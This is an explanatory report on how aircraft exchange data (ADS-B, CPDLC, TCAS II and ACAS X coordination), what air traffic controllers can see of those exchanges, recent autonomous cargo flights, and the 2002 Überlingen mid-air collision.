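# Machine-to-machine communication between autonomous aircraft and its oversight by air traffic control

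## What do aircraft send to each other, and what does a controller see?

Machine-to-machine communication between aircraft is the exchange of data between onboard systems, directly or through computers on the ground, without a person writing or reading each message. Airliners have relied on it for decades. Their transponders, the radio units that reply to radar signals, also reply to signals from other aircraft, and collision avoidance equipment uses those replies to command a climb or descent within seconds. Developers of autonomous aircraft want to use similar exchanges earlier in a flight for more routine decisions, such as which of two aircraft lands first.

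In air traffic control (ATC), human controllers keep aircraft apart by issuing clearances and instructions. A clearance is permission to fly a certain route or height, or to take off or land. A controller needs to know each aircraft's current position and its intent, meaning its planned movements. Sensors supply the positions, and intent comes mostly from the controller's own clearances, because a crew under ATC flies what the controller has approved.

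### How a controller keeps aircraft apart

Separation is the minimum distance or time required between two aircraft. Where radar covers the airspace, the usual minimum is 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) horizontally on long-distance routes and 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) near airports, or 1,000 feet vertically. The controller looks for pairs of aircraft whose paths would bring them closer than the minimum and changes the height, heading or speed of one of them.

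Not all aircraft get this service. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control. The controller's first priority is separating aircraft that fly under instrument flight rules (IFR), which airliners use and which allow flight in cloud, according to *Section 5. Surveillance Systems* in the FAA's manual for pilots. In much of the airspace, pilots flying under visual flight rules (VFR) look out for other traffic themselves. A controller may warn them about a nearby aircraft, but only if it appears on the display and the controller's workload allows.

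Controllers can also use visual separation, in which a pilot who has the other aircraft in sight agrees to stay clear of it. AVweb's *FAA Makes Helicopter Separation Ban Permanent* reports that a temporary FAA restriction from March becomes permanent on 24 December 2026. Under the restriction, controllers in busy airspace may not rely on this method where helicopters or powered-lift aircraft cross arriving or departing traffic. Powered-lift aircraft, which include most air taxis, take off vertically and cruise on wings. Controllers will have to keep them apart from airliners by other means, so the quality of the picture on the screen will matter more.

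The controller's picture of traffic began with primary radar, which sends out radio waves and times their reflections. It needs no equipment on the aircraft. But small aircraft return a weak signal, hills and the curve of the earth hide low traffic, and the filter that removes slow or stationary objects can also remove aircraft flying at certain speeds. All of these weaknesses make a small drone flying near the ground harder to detect.

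Secondary radar relies on a transponder aboard the aircraft. A ground station sends an interrogation, and the transponder replies with a code and usually an altitude, in a signal much stronger than a radar reflection. Mode S, the more advanced transponder system, gives each aircraft a unique address and also carries short data messages. The FAA warns that in areas with only secondary radar, an aircraft with neither a transponder nor a position broadcast cannot receive radar service.

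The position broadcast is called ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). An aircraft determines its position by satellite navigation and transmits it, with its velocity and identity, to any receiver in range. Sending is called ADS-B Out and receiving ADS-B In. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Transforming Aviation* (2026) that ADS-B Out transmits at least once a second, while radar sweeps every 5 to 12 seconds. An airliner at 450 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in 12 seconds, so a controller with the faster updates can spot an unexpected turn sooner.

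ADS-B does not show every aircraft. US rules require ADS-B Out only in certain airspace and exempt some aircraft built without electrical systems, such as gliders and balloons. Some military and police flights may switch it off. The FAA also generally prohibits or limits ADS-B Out transmissions from certain drones, partly because so many drones could saturate the frequencies and degrade the service for crewed aircraft. GAO found from applications that most drone operators with permission to fly beyond their own sight use ADS-B In to detect and avoid crewed aircraft. A drone operator can therefore often detect a helicopter through ADS-B when neither the helicopter's pilot nor the controller receives an ADS-B signal from the drone.

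Controllers receive aircraft positions automatically but still give most instructions by voice. The controller speaks an instruction on a shared frequency, the pilot reads it back, and every other crew on that frequency hears both. Controllers can also send a clearance as text to a cockpit screen through controller–pilot data link communications (CPDLC). The crew accepts or refuses it with a standard message, and other crews do not see the exchange. Over oceans, where radar does not reach, control centres combine CPDLC with automatic dependent surveillance–contract (ADS-C), in which the aircraft's computer reports its position to the centre at set intervals and can include the next points on its route.

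### Three layers, and the time in each

Aviation relies on more than one safeguard. One of them, strategic deconfliction, removes conflicts between planned flights, mostly before take-off. There may be hours to do this for an airline schedule, but perhaps only minutes for a delivery drone whose operator files a route just before launch.

Tactical separation resolves conflicts in flight, while there is still room for an ordinary turn or change of height. This is the controller's main work, and there are a few minutes to do it. If two airliners fly head-on at 450 knots each, the gap between them shrinks by 15 nautical miles a minute, so they would use up the 5-mile minimum in 20 seconds. To preserve that minimum, the controller has to notice the conflict, give an instruction, hear the read-back and leave time for the aircraft to respond before they are 5 miles apart.

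Collision avoidance is the last layer. It acts when separation has failed or is about to fail, with well under a minute to work. On most airliners, TCAS II does this. It is one version of what international rules call an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), and it gives the crew a resolution advisory (RA), a command to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The Traffic Information Service, which sends radar positions from the ground to suitably equipped cockpits, illustrates the timescale. The FAA says the service alerts a pilot when a collision could be 34 seconds away. Its data refresh about every 5 seconds, so the pilot gets six or seven updates in that time. The alert only helps the pilot look in the right direction, and the FAA does not authorise any avoiding manoeuvre based on it.

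An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to look out for other traffic, so it needs a substitute, which the industry calls detect and avoid. Reliable Robotics, a Californian company that is automating cargo planes, divides the remote pilot's task into remaining well clear of other traffic and, if that fails, avoiding a collision. Its system supports both with ACAS X, a set of collision avoidance algorithms that the FAA developed to improve on TCAS II. Remaining well clear falls somewhere between the controller's tactical separation and last-second collision avoidance, and it need not involve a controller.

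### What the messages do

The simplest message reports an aircraft's position. The main example is ADS-B Out, which transmits position, identity, ground track and other data, according to Garmin's *ADS-B System Overview*. The message requires no reply, and the sender does not learn who received it.

A message about intent tells the receiver what an aircraft is about to do, which its position cannot show. If two aircraft are on converging tracks and one is about to turn away, a receiver that has only their positions would have to assume that neither will turn. Some intent data already reaches the ground. Mode S transponders on many airliners report the altitude that the crew has selected on the autopilot, and some European control centres display it. The FAA's *Charting Aviation's Future* (2022) proposed going much further, with a shared network over which vehicles, operators and airports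 would exchange both location and intent. Software would filter the data so that people received only what they could act on, and somebody would have to decide in advance which data a controller would see.

Agreeing on a manoeuvre takes more than a one-way broadcast, because one side must propose it and the other must reply. CPDLC supports this exchange between a controller and a crew. TCAS II supports a narrower form between two aircraft, whose units coordinate so that the aircraft don't both climb. Small drones have no equivalent system for coordinating with crewed aircraft. FAA officials told GAO that existing technology is too limited and that two-way communication between drones and other aircraft will need new technology. The FAA intends to write performance standards for it, but GAO found no technical milestones for achieving this communication.

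### Which way the messages travel

The route a message takes matters to a controller because it determines whether a ground station could receive a copy. Direct radio between aircraft, called vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V), is quick and needs no infrastructure. ADS-B broadcasts and coordination messages between TCAS II units travel this way. A ground station within range can pick up these signals, but reception alone does not put them on a controller's display.

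Other messages pass through a service on the ground. In the United States, ADS-B uses two frequencies, and an aircraft equipped for one may not receive the other, so ground stations rebroadcast each frequency's messages on the other. Drone operators also use ground services to share planned routes. In July 2024 the FAA (2024) authorised Zipline and Wing, two delivery companies, to fly in the same airspace near Dallas beyond their pilots' sight. The companies keep their drones apart by sharing their routes through UAS traffic management (UTM), a network of software services that coordinates drone flights without controllers.

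Satellites carry messages beyond the radio horizon and the reach of ground networks. *Reliable Robotics Pursues FAA Certification for Network-Agnostic UAS Datalink System* (Oxford, 2026) describes the company's design for a link that combines Iridium satellites in low orbit, Viasat satellites in geostationary orbit, and ground radio stations for crowded areas such as airport terminals. Several links run at once, so the aircraft can stay connected if one fails. The choice of satellite affects delay. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to geostationary orbit and back down, which matters little for a route change but more when the aircraft has only seconds to act.

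The design connects an uncrewed aircraft with its remote pilot and ATC. It also goes beyond replacing a cockpit radio by letting uncrewed aircraft share traffic information with each other. According to Oxford, it supports "cooperative separation automation", which is software that helps aircraft keep apart by exchanging data.

On 19 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator of radio spectrum, agreed to open the 450 MHz band to safety data links between the ground and aircraft, as Cole (2026) reports in *FCC Opens 450 MHz Band For Aviation Safety Data Links*. The band had been limited to voice for high-altitude private aviation. Kurz writes in *FCC Modernizes Drone Communications, Detection Rules* that the new rules cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft and set up nationwide licensing.

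| Message | Sender | Receiver | Does the controller see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transponder reply with code and altitude | Aircraft | Ground radar and nearby collision avoidance units | Yes, as a labelled target |
| ADS-B position broadcast | Aircraft | Any receiver in range | Yes, where ATC has ground stations |
| Text clearance and reply (CPDLC) | Controller or crew | Crew or controller | Yes, as one of the two parties |
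| TCAS II coordination | Aircraft | The other aircraft | No; some centres display the resulting RA |
| Planned drone route through UTM | Drone operator | Other operators' software | Not routinely |
| Command over a control link | Remote pilot | Uncrewed aircraft | No; the controller sees the aircraft's response |

Controllers do not see UTM routes on their screens, by design. The FAA argues that drone operations can grow only if each new flight places no extra demand on controllers, so it wants them to be able to serve their own traffic without considering every drone. That is reasonable while drones and the controllers' traffic use different airspace, but harder to sustain where a cargo drone and an airliner share an airport.

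### What flies in late 2026

An automated aircraft, such as an airliner on autopilot, carries out tasks set by a pilot, who watches and is ready to take over. A pilot on the ground commands a remotely piloted aircraft over a data link. In an autonomous aircraft, software chooses actions during the flight, such as a new route around a storm, while a remote supervisor on the ground oversees one or more such aircraft. Companies use "autonomous" loosely, and many aircraft they call autonomous also have a pilot in charge.

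In September 2026, the Californian air-taxi developer Joby Aviation flew a converted Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo plane, 3,199 miles in stages from California to North Carolina. The company's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) reports that the system taxied, took off, navigated and landed with no control inputs from the safety pilot on board. Another pilot was on the ground, up to 2,323 miles away. This pilot remained in charge, could update the flight plan and spoke to controllers over the Caravan's standard radios, as Case explains in *'First' trans-USA autonomous flight*. To a controller, the exchange would have sounded much like any other. The aircraft flew under an experimental certificate for research and development, and FAA rules required the safety pilot, according to New Atlas' *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous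 flight completed*.

For a week in late August, Elroy Air flew its Chaparral cargo aircraft from Houma-Terrebonne Airport in Louisiana with nobody aboard. The Chaparral takes off vertically and carries more than 500 pounds. Popa (2026) reports in *A pilotless cargo aircraft flew over Louisiana* that air traffic control handled it alongside other traffic. The flights were part of the federal eVTOL Integration Pilot Program (eIPP), which tests air taxis and autonomous aircraft in ordinary airspace.

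Reliable Robotics demonstrated its own remotely piloted Caravan at Albuquerque's main airport in October under the same programme. The FAA did not specify whether a safety pilot was aboard, as AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* points out, so the flight is hard to compare with Elroy's. When Reliable's Caravan operates under IFR, the remote pilot is responsible for its safety and responds to ATC clearances, according to Oxford. The company is also testing how its link connects with the FAA's existing voice system.

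In November the FAA authorised Skyways to fly its autonomous V2 aircraft over water, beyond the operator's sight, from a Shell site in Gibson, Louisiana, to a Shell platform in the Gulf. RTTNews (2026) reports that the plan includes a pipeline inspection and a simulated delivery. The FAA granted permission through a Section 927 waiver, which it defines as approval for an operation outside the limits of a specific regulation. The waiver covers only Skyways' flights on this route.

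Small drones far outnumber all of these aircraft. Autonomy Global's *FAA Leaders Tell XPONENTIAL 2026* reports that an FAA official put the US total for 2024 at 38 million drone flights, more than 16 million of them commercial. Drone pilots must ordinarily keep their aircraft in sight, and they do not normally speak to controllers. By December 2025 the FAA had approved over 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight, according to GAO. A general rule for such flights was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

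Passenger aircraft are further from flying without pilots. Joby's electric air taxis have a pilot on board, according to Engadget's *Joby Aviation completed a fully autonomous flight from California to North Carolina*. Reliable's first product will also keep a pilot in the cockpit, and its chief executive expects certification in 18 to 24 months. He estimates that certifying a version with the pilot on the ground could take at least three years, according to UA.News' *Reliable Robotics raises $115 million and surpasses $1 billion valuation*.

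These flights mostly keep the old arrangement, in which one person is responsible for one aircraft at a time. NASA and Wisk, another air taxi developer, have begun to study a different ratio by simulating one person on the ground supervising three autonomous aircraft on instrument routes in the San Francisco Bay Area (Ryan, 2026, *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*). A controller who gave instructions to all three in quick succession would have to wait for the same person to answer each one.

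## How do two aircraft agree on an avoidance manoeuvre by themselves?

TCAS II is the main system in service that lets two aircraft agree on an avoidance manoeuvre without a controller. About 30,000 aircraft worldwide carry equipment of this class, according to *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* (2024) by Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS programme. Its designers kept the system independent of ground equipment and of the aircraft's own navigation computers because it has to work when a controller or a crew has made a mistake. It uses the other aircraft's transponder replies and a few readings from its own aircraft, such as altitude, and takes no account of clearances or of what either crew intends.

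### From interrogation to advisory

A Mode S transponder transmits its address about once a second, unprompted. A TCAS II unit nearby picks up the address and interrogates that aircraft on 1030 MHz, and the transponder replies on 1090 MHz. The delay before the reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives a rough bearing, and the reply contains the altitude. According to the FAA's booklet on TCAS II, the unit must track aircraft reliably out to 14 nautical miles. It interrogates a distant aircraft every five seconds, increasing to once a second as the aircraft gets closer.

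Ground radars use the same two frequencies as TCAS II, so too many interrogations would interfere with ATC. Each TCAS II unit broadcasts its presence every 8 to 10 seconds, counts the other units in range and reduces its own transmissions as that number grows. Some units also save transmissions by tracking distant traffic through ADS-B. They check the broadcast position with an interrogation once a minute, then every ten seconds, and return to interrogating once a second before any alert, so that no alert is based only on a position broadcast by another aircraft.

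From successive replies the unit calculates how fast the two aircraft are closing, both in distance and in height. It then estimates the time left before their closest approach, which engineers call tau:

tau in seconds = distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots × 3,600

A similar calculation gives the time until the two aircraft are at the same height. The unit issues an alert only if both the horizontal and the vertical tests indicate danger. Time is a better trigger than distance because a crew has much less time to react to a military jet than to a light aircraft at the same distance.

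But time alone is an inadequate test of danger when aircraft close slowly. If one airliner is drifting towards another at 20 knots from half a nautical mile away, tau is still 90 seconds, although a small turn could bring them together almost at once. TCAS II therefore also has minimum distances, up to 1.1 nautical miles at cruising height, inside which it can issue an RA however slowly the aircraft are closing.

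The unit gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare, but not to manoeuvre. An RA commands a vertical speed. The thresholds depend on height, because aircraft near airports routinely fly closer together and longer warnings there would produce too many unnecessary alerts. The FAA's booklet gives these values:

| Own altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory (seconds before closest approach) | RA (seconds before closest approach) | Vertical distance sought (feet) |
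|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 | None | None |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 | 20 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 | 25 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 | 30 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 | 35 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 700 |

To choose between climbing and descending, the unit projects the other aircraft's path to the closest approach and simulates both manoeuvres for its own aircraft. The simulation assumes that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds, accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity and reaches a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute. The unit picks the direction that gives more vertical distance at the closest approach. If that direction would take the aircraft through the other's height, the unit picks the opposite one, provided that it also achieves the target distance.

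The unit then selects the mildest command that will keep the aircraft safely apart. Suchy reports that in US monitoring, about 55% of RAs call for the crew to keep their existing vertical speed, and only about a quarter call for a climb or descent.

### The message that restricts the other aircraft

If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the unit that first detects the threat selects an upward or downward manoeuvre for its own aircraft and transmits a restriction to the other. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates air traffic management in Europe, gives the example "do not pass above", which a unit sends when its own aircraft is going to climb. The receiving unit must then select a downward command, but it sets the strength of that command itself. Both units repeat their restrictions at least once a second for as long as the RA lasts.

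Usually one unit detects the threat slightly before the other, so it is clear which chooses first. Occasionally both detect it at the same moment and choose the same manoeuvre, such as a climb. The unit with the higher Mode S address must then reverse its choice, while the other keeps its own. Because no two aircraft should share an address, both units can reach the same answer without exchanging more messages. The address does not indicate which aircraft is better placed to climb.

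EUROCONTROL considers the word "coordination" misleading, because each unit only announces its intention. The units do not negotiate, and an aircraft has no way to explain that it cannot comply. Many encounters need an RA on only one aircraft. In European monitoring, only one of two TCAS-equipped aircraft received an RA in 80% of RA encounters, and both received one in 16%. The remaining 4% involved an aircraft without TCAS. For example, if one aircraft is climbing towards another in level flight, a prompt response by the climbing crew may remove the threat before the other unit issues an RA.

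### A head-on encounter, second by second

Suppose that two airliners, A and B, fly straight at each other at 35,000 feet, each at 450 knots. They close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile every second. Suppose also that A's TCAS II unit detects the threat one second before B's, and that both crews respond exactly as the FAA assumes pilots will. The timings below follow from that response and the FAA's thresholds.

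| Seconds to closest approach | Nautical miles apart | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 14 | The aircraft come within the range at which TCAS II must track reliably |
| 48 | 12 | Both crews hear "Traffic, traffic" |
| 35 | 8.75 | A's unit commands a climb and tells B's unit not to pass above |
| 34 | 8.5 | B's unit commands a descent and sends the matching restriction |
| 30 | 7.5 | A's crew begins to climb; B's crew begins to descend a second later |
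| 26 | 6.5 | Both aircraft have reached 1,500 feet a minute |
| 16 | 4 | They are 600 feet apart vertically, and the command weakens to "Level off, level off" |
| 0 | 0 | They pass at least 600 feet apart vertically |

Each aircraft has moved only about 300 feet by the time the command weakens. After the aircraft pass each other, both crews hear "Clear of conflict" and return to their cleared height. The aircraft take about a second to exchange restrictions, while the crews take five seconds to react.

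The manoeuvre leaves some room for error. If B's crew ignored the command and stayed level, A alone would still gain 600 feet with four or five seconds to spare. If A's crew also started five seconds late, the aircraft would pass about 590 feet apart, slightly less than the system's target. But if B climbed, A's climb would not help much.

### When one crew does the opposite

TCAS II can reverse a climb or descend command when the other aircraft moves in a way that defeats it. A crew that has heard "Climb, climb" then hears "Descend, descend NOW" and is expected to respond within two and a half seconds. In an encounter between two TCAS II aircraft, the one with the lower address may start such a reversal, but only once, and the other has to follow. Suchy describes reversals as very rare.

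The earliest versions of TCAS II could not reverse a command in an encounter between two aircraft that both carried the system. Version 7.0, available from 1999, could, but not in every case. If one crew followed its RA and the other flew opposite to its own, both aircraft might climb or descend together, and version 7.0 did not reverse the command as long as they stayed within 100 feet of each other in height. EUROCONTROL calls this a vertical chase, and the system gave the crew who had obeyed their RA no way to escape it.

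Two airliners carrying the older version 6.04a nearly collided this way over Japan in 2001. A Boeing 747 crew followed a controller's instruction to descend when their RA called for a climb, while a DC-10 crew correctly followed an RA to descend. Violent last-moment manoeuvres prevented a collision but injured 100 people. The aircraft that collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 both had version 7.0. In the next five years, EUROCONTROL counted eight more cases of this geometry in European airspace.

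Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar describe in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* how European analysts reported the weakness and proposed a correction, which a group at the US standards body RTCA then assessed. This work led to version 7.1, which checks whether each aircraft is moving in the commanded direction. If one is not, the system stops assuming that it will comply, reverses the command of the crew who are complying and changes the other crew's command to match what they are already doing. In doing so, it sets aside the usual rule that gives one aircraft priority based on its address.

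Version 7.1 makes this reversal only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first RA and at least four remain before closest approach. At cruising height, an RA can come 35 seconds before closest approach, which leaves a 21-second window for the reversal. Between 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground, the RA comes 15 seconds before, which leaves about one second. The correction therefore helps much less at the heights where air taxis and helicopters spend more of their time.

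Version 7.1 also replaced the command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old command always meant that the crew should climb or descend more slowly, but some crews did the reverse. A EUROCONTROL study found 15 such opposite responses in French airspace in 2004 and 2005. The new command requires crews to level off even where a smaller change would be enough. Some aircraft still use older versions, which US rules permit in some airspace. The old command accounted for about 20% of RAs in the US monitoring that Suchy presented in 2024.

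### What the exchange cannot do

The coordination message can restrict another aircraft to passing above or below. It cannot carry a request to slow down, a proposed landing order or a reason. These limits make the exchange fast and testable, but they also make TCAS II a poor template for routine negotiation between autonomous aircraft. If several aircraft are in conflict, the units still coordinate in pairs. Fewer than 1% of RAs today involve multiple threats, though these could become more common where many drones or air taxis share a small area. TCAS II was designed for at most 24 aircraft within five nautical miles.

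TCAS II gives only vertical commands. Its directional antenna measures bearing too roughly to show reliably on which side another aircraft will pass, so it cannot safely command a turn. TCAS II also assumes that an aircraft can climb at 2,500 feet a minute if the first command proves too weak, which excludes many light aircraft and drones.

Below about 1,100 feet above the ground, the system stops issuing commands to descend, and below about 1,000 feet it stops issuing all RAs. These limits keep it from sending a crew into terrain or distracting them during landing. Warnings of terrain or wind shear, a sudden change in wind, override RAs at any height. The system would therefore not protect an airliner on final approach from a drone near the runway, even if the drone had a transponder.

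TCAS II can also issue unnecessary alerts because it ignores the crew's intentions. The crew of a fast-climbing aircraft may plan to level off 1,000 feet below another, which is normal separation, but the TCAS II units detect only that the two aircraft are closing in height. Suchy lists these level-offs as a major source of unnecessary alerts. In over two-thirds of RAs in Europe, the aircraft had not lost separation when the alert came. Some of those alerts were still useful, because crews need to act before separation is lost, and an alert can be judged unnecessary only in hindsight.

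### ACAS X and the table of costs

TCAS II chooses manoeuvres using rules that engineers wrote by hand and revised in response to accidents and monitoring. In 2009 the FAA began funding a successor, ACAS X, which chooses by comparing the penalties assigned to its options. In a review of collision avoidance research, Katz (2025) places both among the solutions that regulators have validated and accepted.

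Designers do most of the work on computers before any flight. They describe an encounter as a set of possible states, each a combination of the two aircraft's positions and velocities. They assign a very high penalty to a near-collision and lower penalties to an alert, a reversal, a command to cross the other aircraft's height and other undesirable events. A probabilistic model gives the chance that one state will lead to another, allowing for differences in how pilots fly.

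A method called dynamic programming then fills in a table. It starts at the end of the encounter, where the outcome is known, and works backwards in short steps. At each step it calculates:

expected cost of an action = immediate cost + the sum, over every possible next state, of (probability of that state × lowest expected cost from that state)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a near-collision and 20 to an alert. If doing nothing carries a 1 in 100 chance of a near-collision, its expected penalty is 100. If a climb cuts the chance to 1 in 1,000, its expected penalty is 10 for the remaining risk plus 20 for the alert, or 30 in all, so the system commands a climb. If the original chance was only 1 in 1,000, doing nothing would have an expected penalty of 10 and any alert at least 20, so the system would not issue one.

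In flight, the ACAS X unit updates its measurements about once a second. Since every measurement contains some error, the unit calculates a range of possible positions and velocities, with a probability for each. It looks up those states in the table and selects the action with the lowest expected penalty, which may be to do nothing. This step is quick because the heavy calculation is already complete.

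With this method, somebody has to decide explicitly how many unnecessary alerts to accept to prevent one collision. Designers can adapt the system to closely spaced runways by changing its penalties for unwanted outcomes instead of rewriting rules. But engineers can read a rule and argue with it, whereas they learn how a large table behaves mainly by testing it on simulated encounters. In such simulations, ACAS X for airliners reduced near mid-air collisions by about 20% compared with version 7.1, according to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards.

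### Versions for different aircraft

The ACAS X family shares a common design, with different sensors and logic for each class of aircraft. EUROCONTROL gave this status in April 2025:

| Version | Intended aircraft or use | Technical standard | Approved in European airspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners and other large aircraft | First published 2018 | Yes, from March 2025 |
| ACAS Xo | Optional addition to Xa, for example for parallel approaches | First published 2018 | Yes, from March 2025 |
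| ACAS Xu | Larger drones | December 2020 | No |
| ACAS sXu | Drones with a wingspan under 50 feet | December 2022, US only | No |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters | Expected by autumn 2025 | No |
| ACAS Xp | Light aircraft, using received ADS-B only | None; a possible future version | No |

ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) added Xa and Xo to international standards. In February 2025 the European Commission accepted Xa as an alternative to TCAS II version 7.1 on aircraft that must carry collision avoidance equipment. But EUROCONTROL could not say when the first aircraft equipped with Xa would fly in Europe, because some components still needed approval and manufacturers had not confirmed when they would supply it.

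Xa still gives only vertical commands. Xu can also command turns because it can use position data, including ADS-B, that is more precise than the rough bearing available to TCAS II. This suits drones that climb slowly but turn well. EUROCAE (2020), the European counterpart of RTCA, describes Xu as meant for aircraft with widely varying sensors and performance. The Xu standard accompanies a separate one for detect-and-avoid systems.

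Small drones are further behind in Europe. EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2024) announced an assessment of whether sXu could work in the EU, including within U-space, the EU's version of UTM. No version on EUROCONTROL's list is specifically for air taxis, although the helicopter version may come closest to how they fly.

### When unlike systems meet

An airliner with ACAS Xa and one with TCAS II coordinate much as two TCAS II aircraft do. They exchange the same messages and use aircraft addresses in the same way to decide which has priority. Neither crew needs to know which system the other has. Airlines can therefore replace TCAS II gradually, which matters because tens of thousands of aircraft carry it.

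A large drone with ACAS Xu sends a message in two independent parts, one vertical and one horizontal. An airliner's TCAS II unit uses only the vertical part, because it cannot command turns. If the airliner is going to climb, its unit sends the drone an instruction not to pass above, and the drone can descend while also turning away. But the airliner's crew may already be turning, on a clearance that neither system takes into account.

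Some future aircraft will lack the radio equipment for the usual exchange on 1030 and 1090 MHz, or will climb too slowly to respond like an airliner. For these, Xa can send its coordination message through ADS-B. Aircraft will also be able to announce which coordination methods they support, and whether others should treat them as equals in the exchange. EUROCONTROL describes these as provisions for systems that do not yet exist. Several devices already on sale for light aircraft give avoidance advice without coordinating it, so two of them could recommend conflicting manoeuvres.

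### Flying an advisory without a pilot

TCAS II normally has no connection to the autopilot, so when an RA sounds, the crew disconnect the autopilot and fly the command by hand. EUROCONTROL notes one exception. Some Airbus aircraft have a function that links TCAS II to the autopilot and the flight director, the display that guides the pilot's hand-flying. On these aircraft, if the autopilot is on, it flies the commanded vertical speed while the crew watch and can take over.

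There is a good case for automating the response, because the logic assumes that pilots react promptly and with a certain strength, and people vary. Before version 7.0, according to the FAA, pilots ignored most first commands to reverse their existing climb or descent. Startled crews may also overreact, and Suchy warns of deviations of 650 feet or more where 300 to 500 would be enough. Software that responded at once would also save the five seconds that TCAS II allows for a pilot's reaction, which is a third of the total warning at the lowest heights. Designers could use that time to increase the distance between the aircraft, or to alert later and less often.

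But a pilot can catch mistakes that the system cannot. The FAA allows a crew to disregard an RA if following it would endanger the flight, or if they definitely have the other aircraft in sight and can keep clear of it. TCAS II can also issue a "phantom" RA against an aircraft that does not exist, and an autopilot would follow it just as it would a valid one. An Airbus crew can still catch such errors, but an autonomous aircraft would need other sensors or software to do so.

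A remote pilot is only a partial substitute. Sending an alert to the ground through a geostationary satellite and a command back takes about half a second, not counting the pilot's reaction time. That is a tenth of the five seconds allowed for a first response and a fifth of the 2.5 seconds allowed for a reversal. If the link fails, no command arrives, so an uncrewed aircraft that relies on RAs needs to be able to fly them by itself at least in that case.

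European rules do not yet provide a general way for uncrewed aircraft to execute resolution advisories automatically. The European Commission's requirement to carry TCAS II or ACAS Xa excludes uncrewed aircraft, and neither ACAS Xu nor ACAS sXu was approved for use in European airspace in April 2025. A developer who wants software to execute advisories would have to justify it for a particular aircraft and operation, including what the software should do when a controller's instruction contradicts the advisory.

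## What happens when the controller does not know what the aircraft have agreed?

A controller who does not know that a crew has received a resolution advisory may tell the crew to do the opposite. This happened above Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, when a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154M airliner collided at almost 35,000 feet. Both pilots of the Boeing and all 69 people on the Tupolev died, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. European authorities then studied whether to show advisories on controllers' screens. Those studies are still the closest thing to a test of showing controllers what aircraft have agreed.

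### The last 50 seconds over Überlingen

The two aircraft were at 36,000 feet on crossing tracks, the Boeing flying north towards Brussels and the Tupolev west towards Barcelona. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both. At quiet times of night one controller worked while the other rested, and managers had tolerated this for years, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. The controller was also using a second radio frequency to guide an Aero Lloyd flight in to land.

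About two and a half minutes before the collision, the Tupolev's crew began discussing another aircraft at their own height, which they could see on their TCAS display. The controller had not yet noticed the conflict. The table follows the timeline in BFU's *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, the appendices to its report.

| Seconds to collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev | Controller |
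|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
| 38 | | Crew begins to descend | |
| 36 | RA to descend; crew follows it | RA to climb; crew keeps descending | Has no display of either RA |
| 29 | | Crew acknowledges the repeated instruction | Repeats the instruction, then gives the wrong direction for the Boeing |
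| 22 | RA to descend faster | | |
| 13 | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | | |
| 8 | | RA to climb faster | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The TCAS II units had coordinated correctly for one aircraft to descend and the other to climb. In a statement that BFU printed with its report, Switzerland cited a simulation in which the aircraft passed each other safely if both crews followed their first advisories.

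The controller first told the Tupolev's crew to descend seven seconds before the advisories came, so his instruction did not yet contradict any advisory. The crew were already descending on his order when the advisories began. Seven seconds later he repeated the instruction, not knowing that it now contradicted the Tupolev's advisory. The first report of an advisory on his frequency came from the Boeing's crew, 23 seconds after the advisories began, and the Tupolev's crew never reported theirs.

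The cockpit recording shows that the Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. One of them pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet and at their 2 o'clock, ahead and to the right. Flight International reported that it was actually at about 10 o'clock, to the left. It had also begun to descend from 36,000 feet. Because the crew were already below that height, his message made climbing look more dangerous than descending.

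The BFU identified two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late to preserve separation, and the Tupolev's crew followed his instruction to descend instead of their advisory. The countries involved disagreed about how to divide the remaining responsibility. Russia argued that the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision because they were on the same frequency and had heard the controller tell the Tupolev to descend. Switzerland pointed out that the Tupolev was still descending at about 1,900 feet a minute when it passed through 35,000 feet, the height the controller had assigned. Bahrain wanted more emphasis on the managers who had left the controller to work alone.

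### The warnings of 2001

The near-collision over Japan in 2001 had already shown the danger. As at Überlingen the following year, one crew followed the controller, the other followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended.

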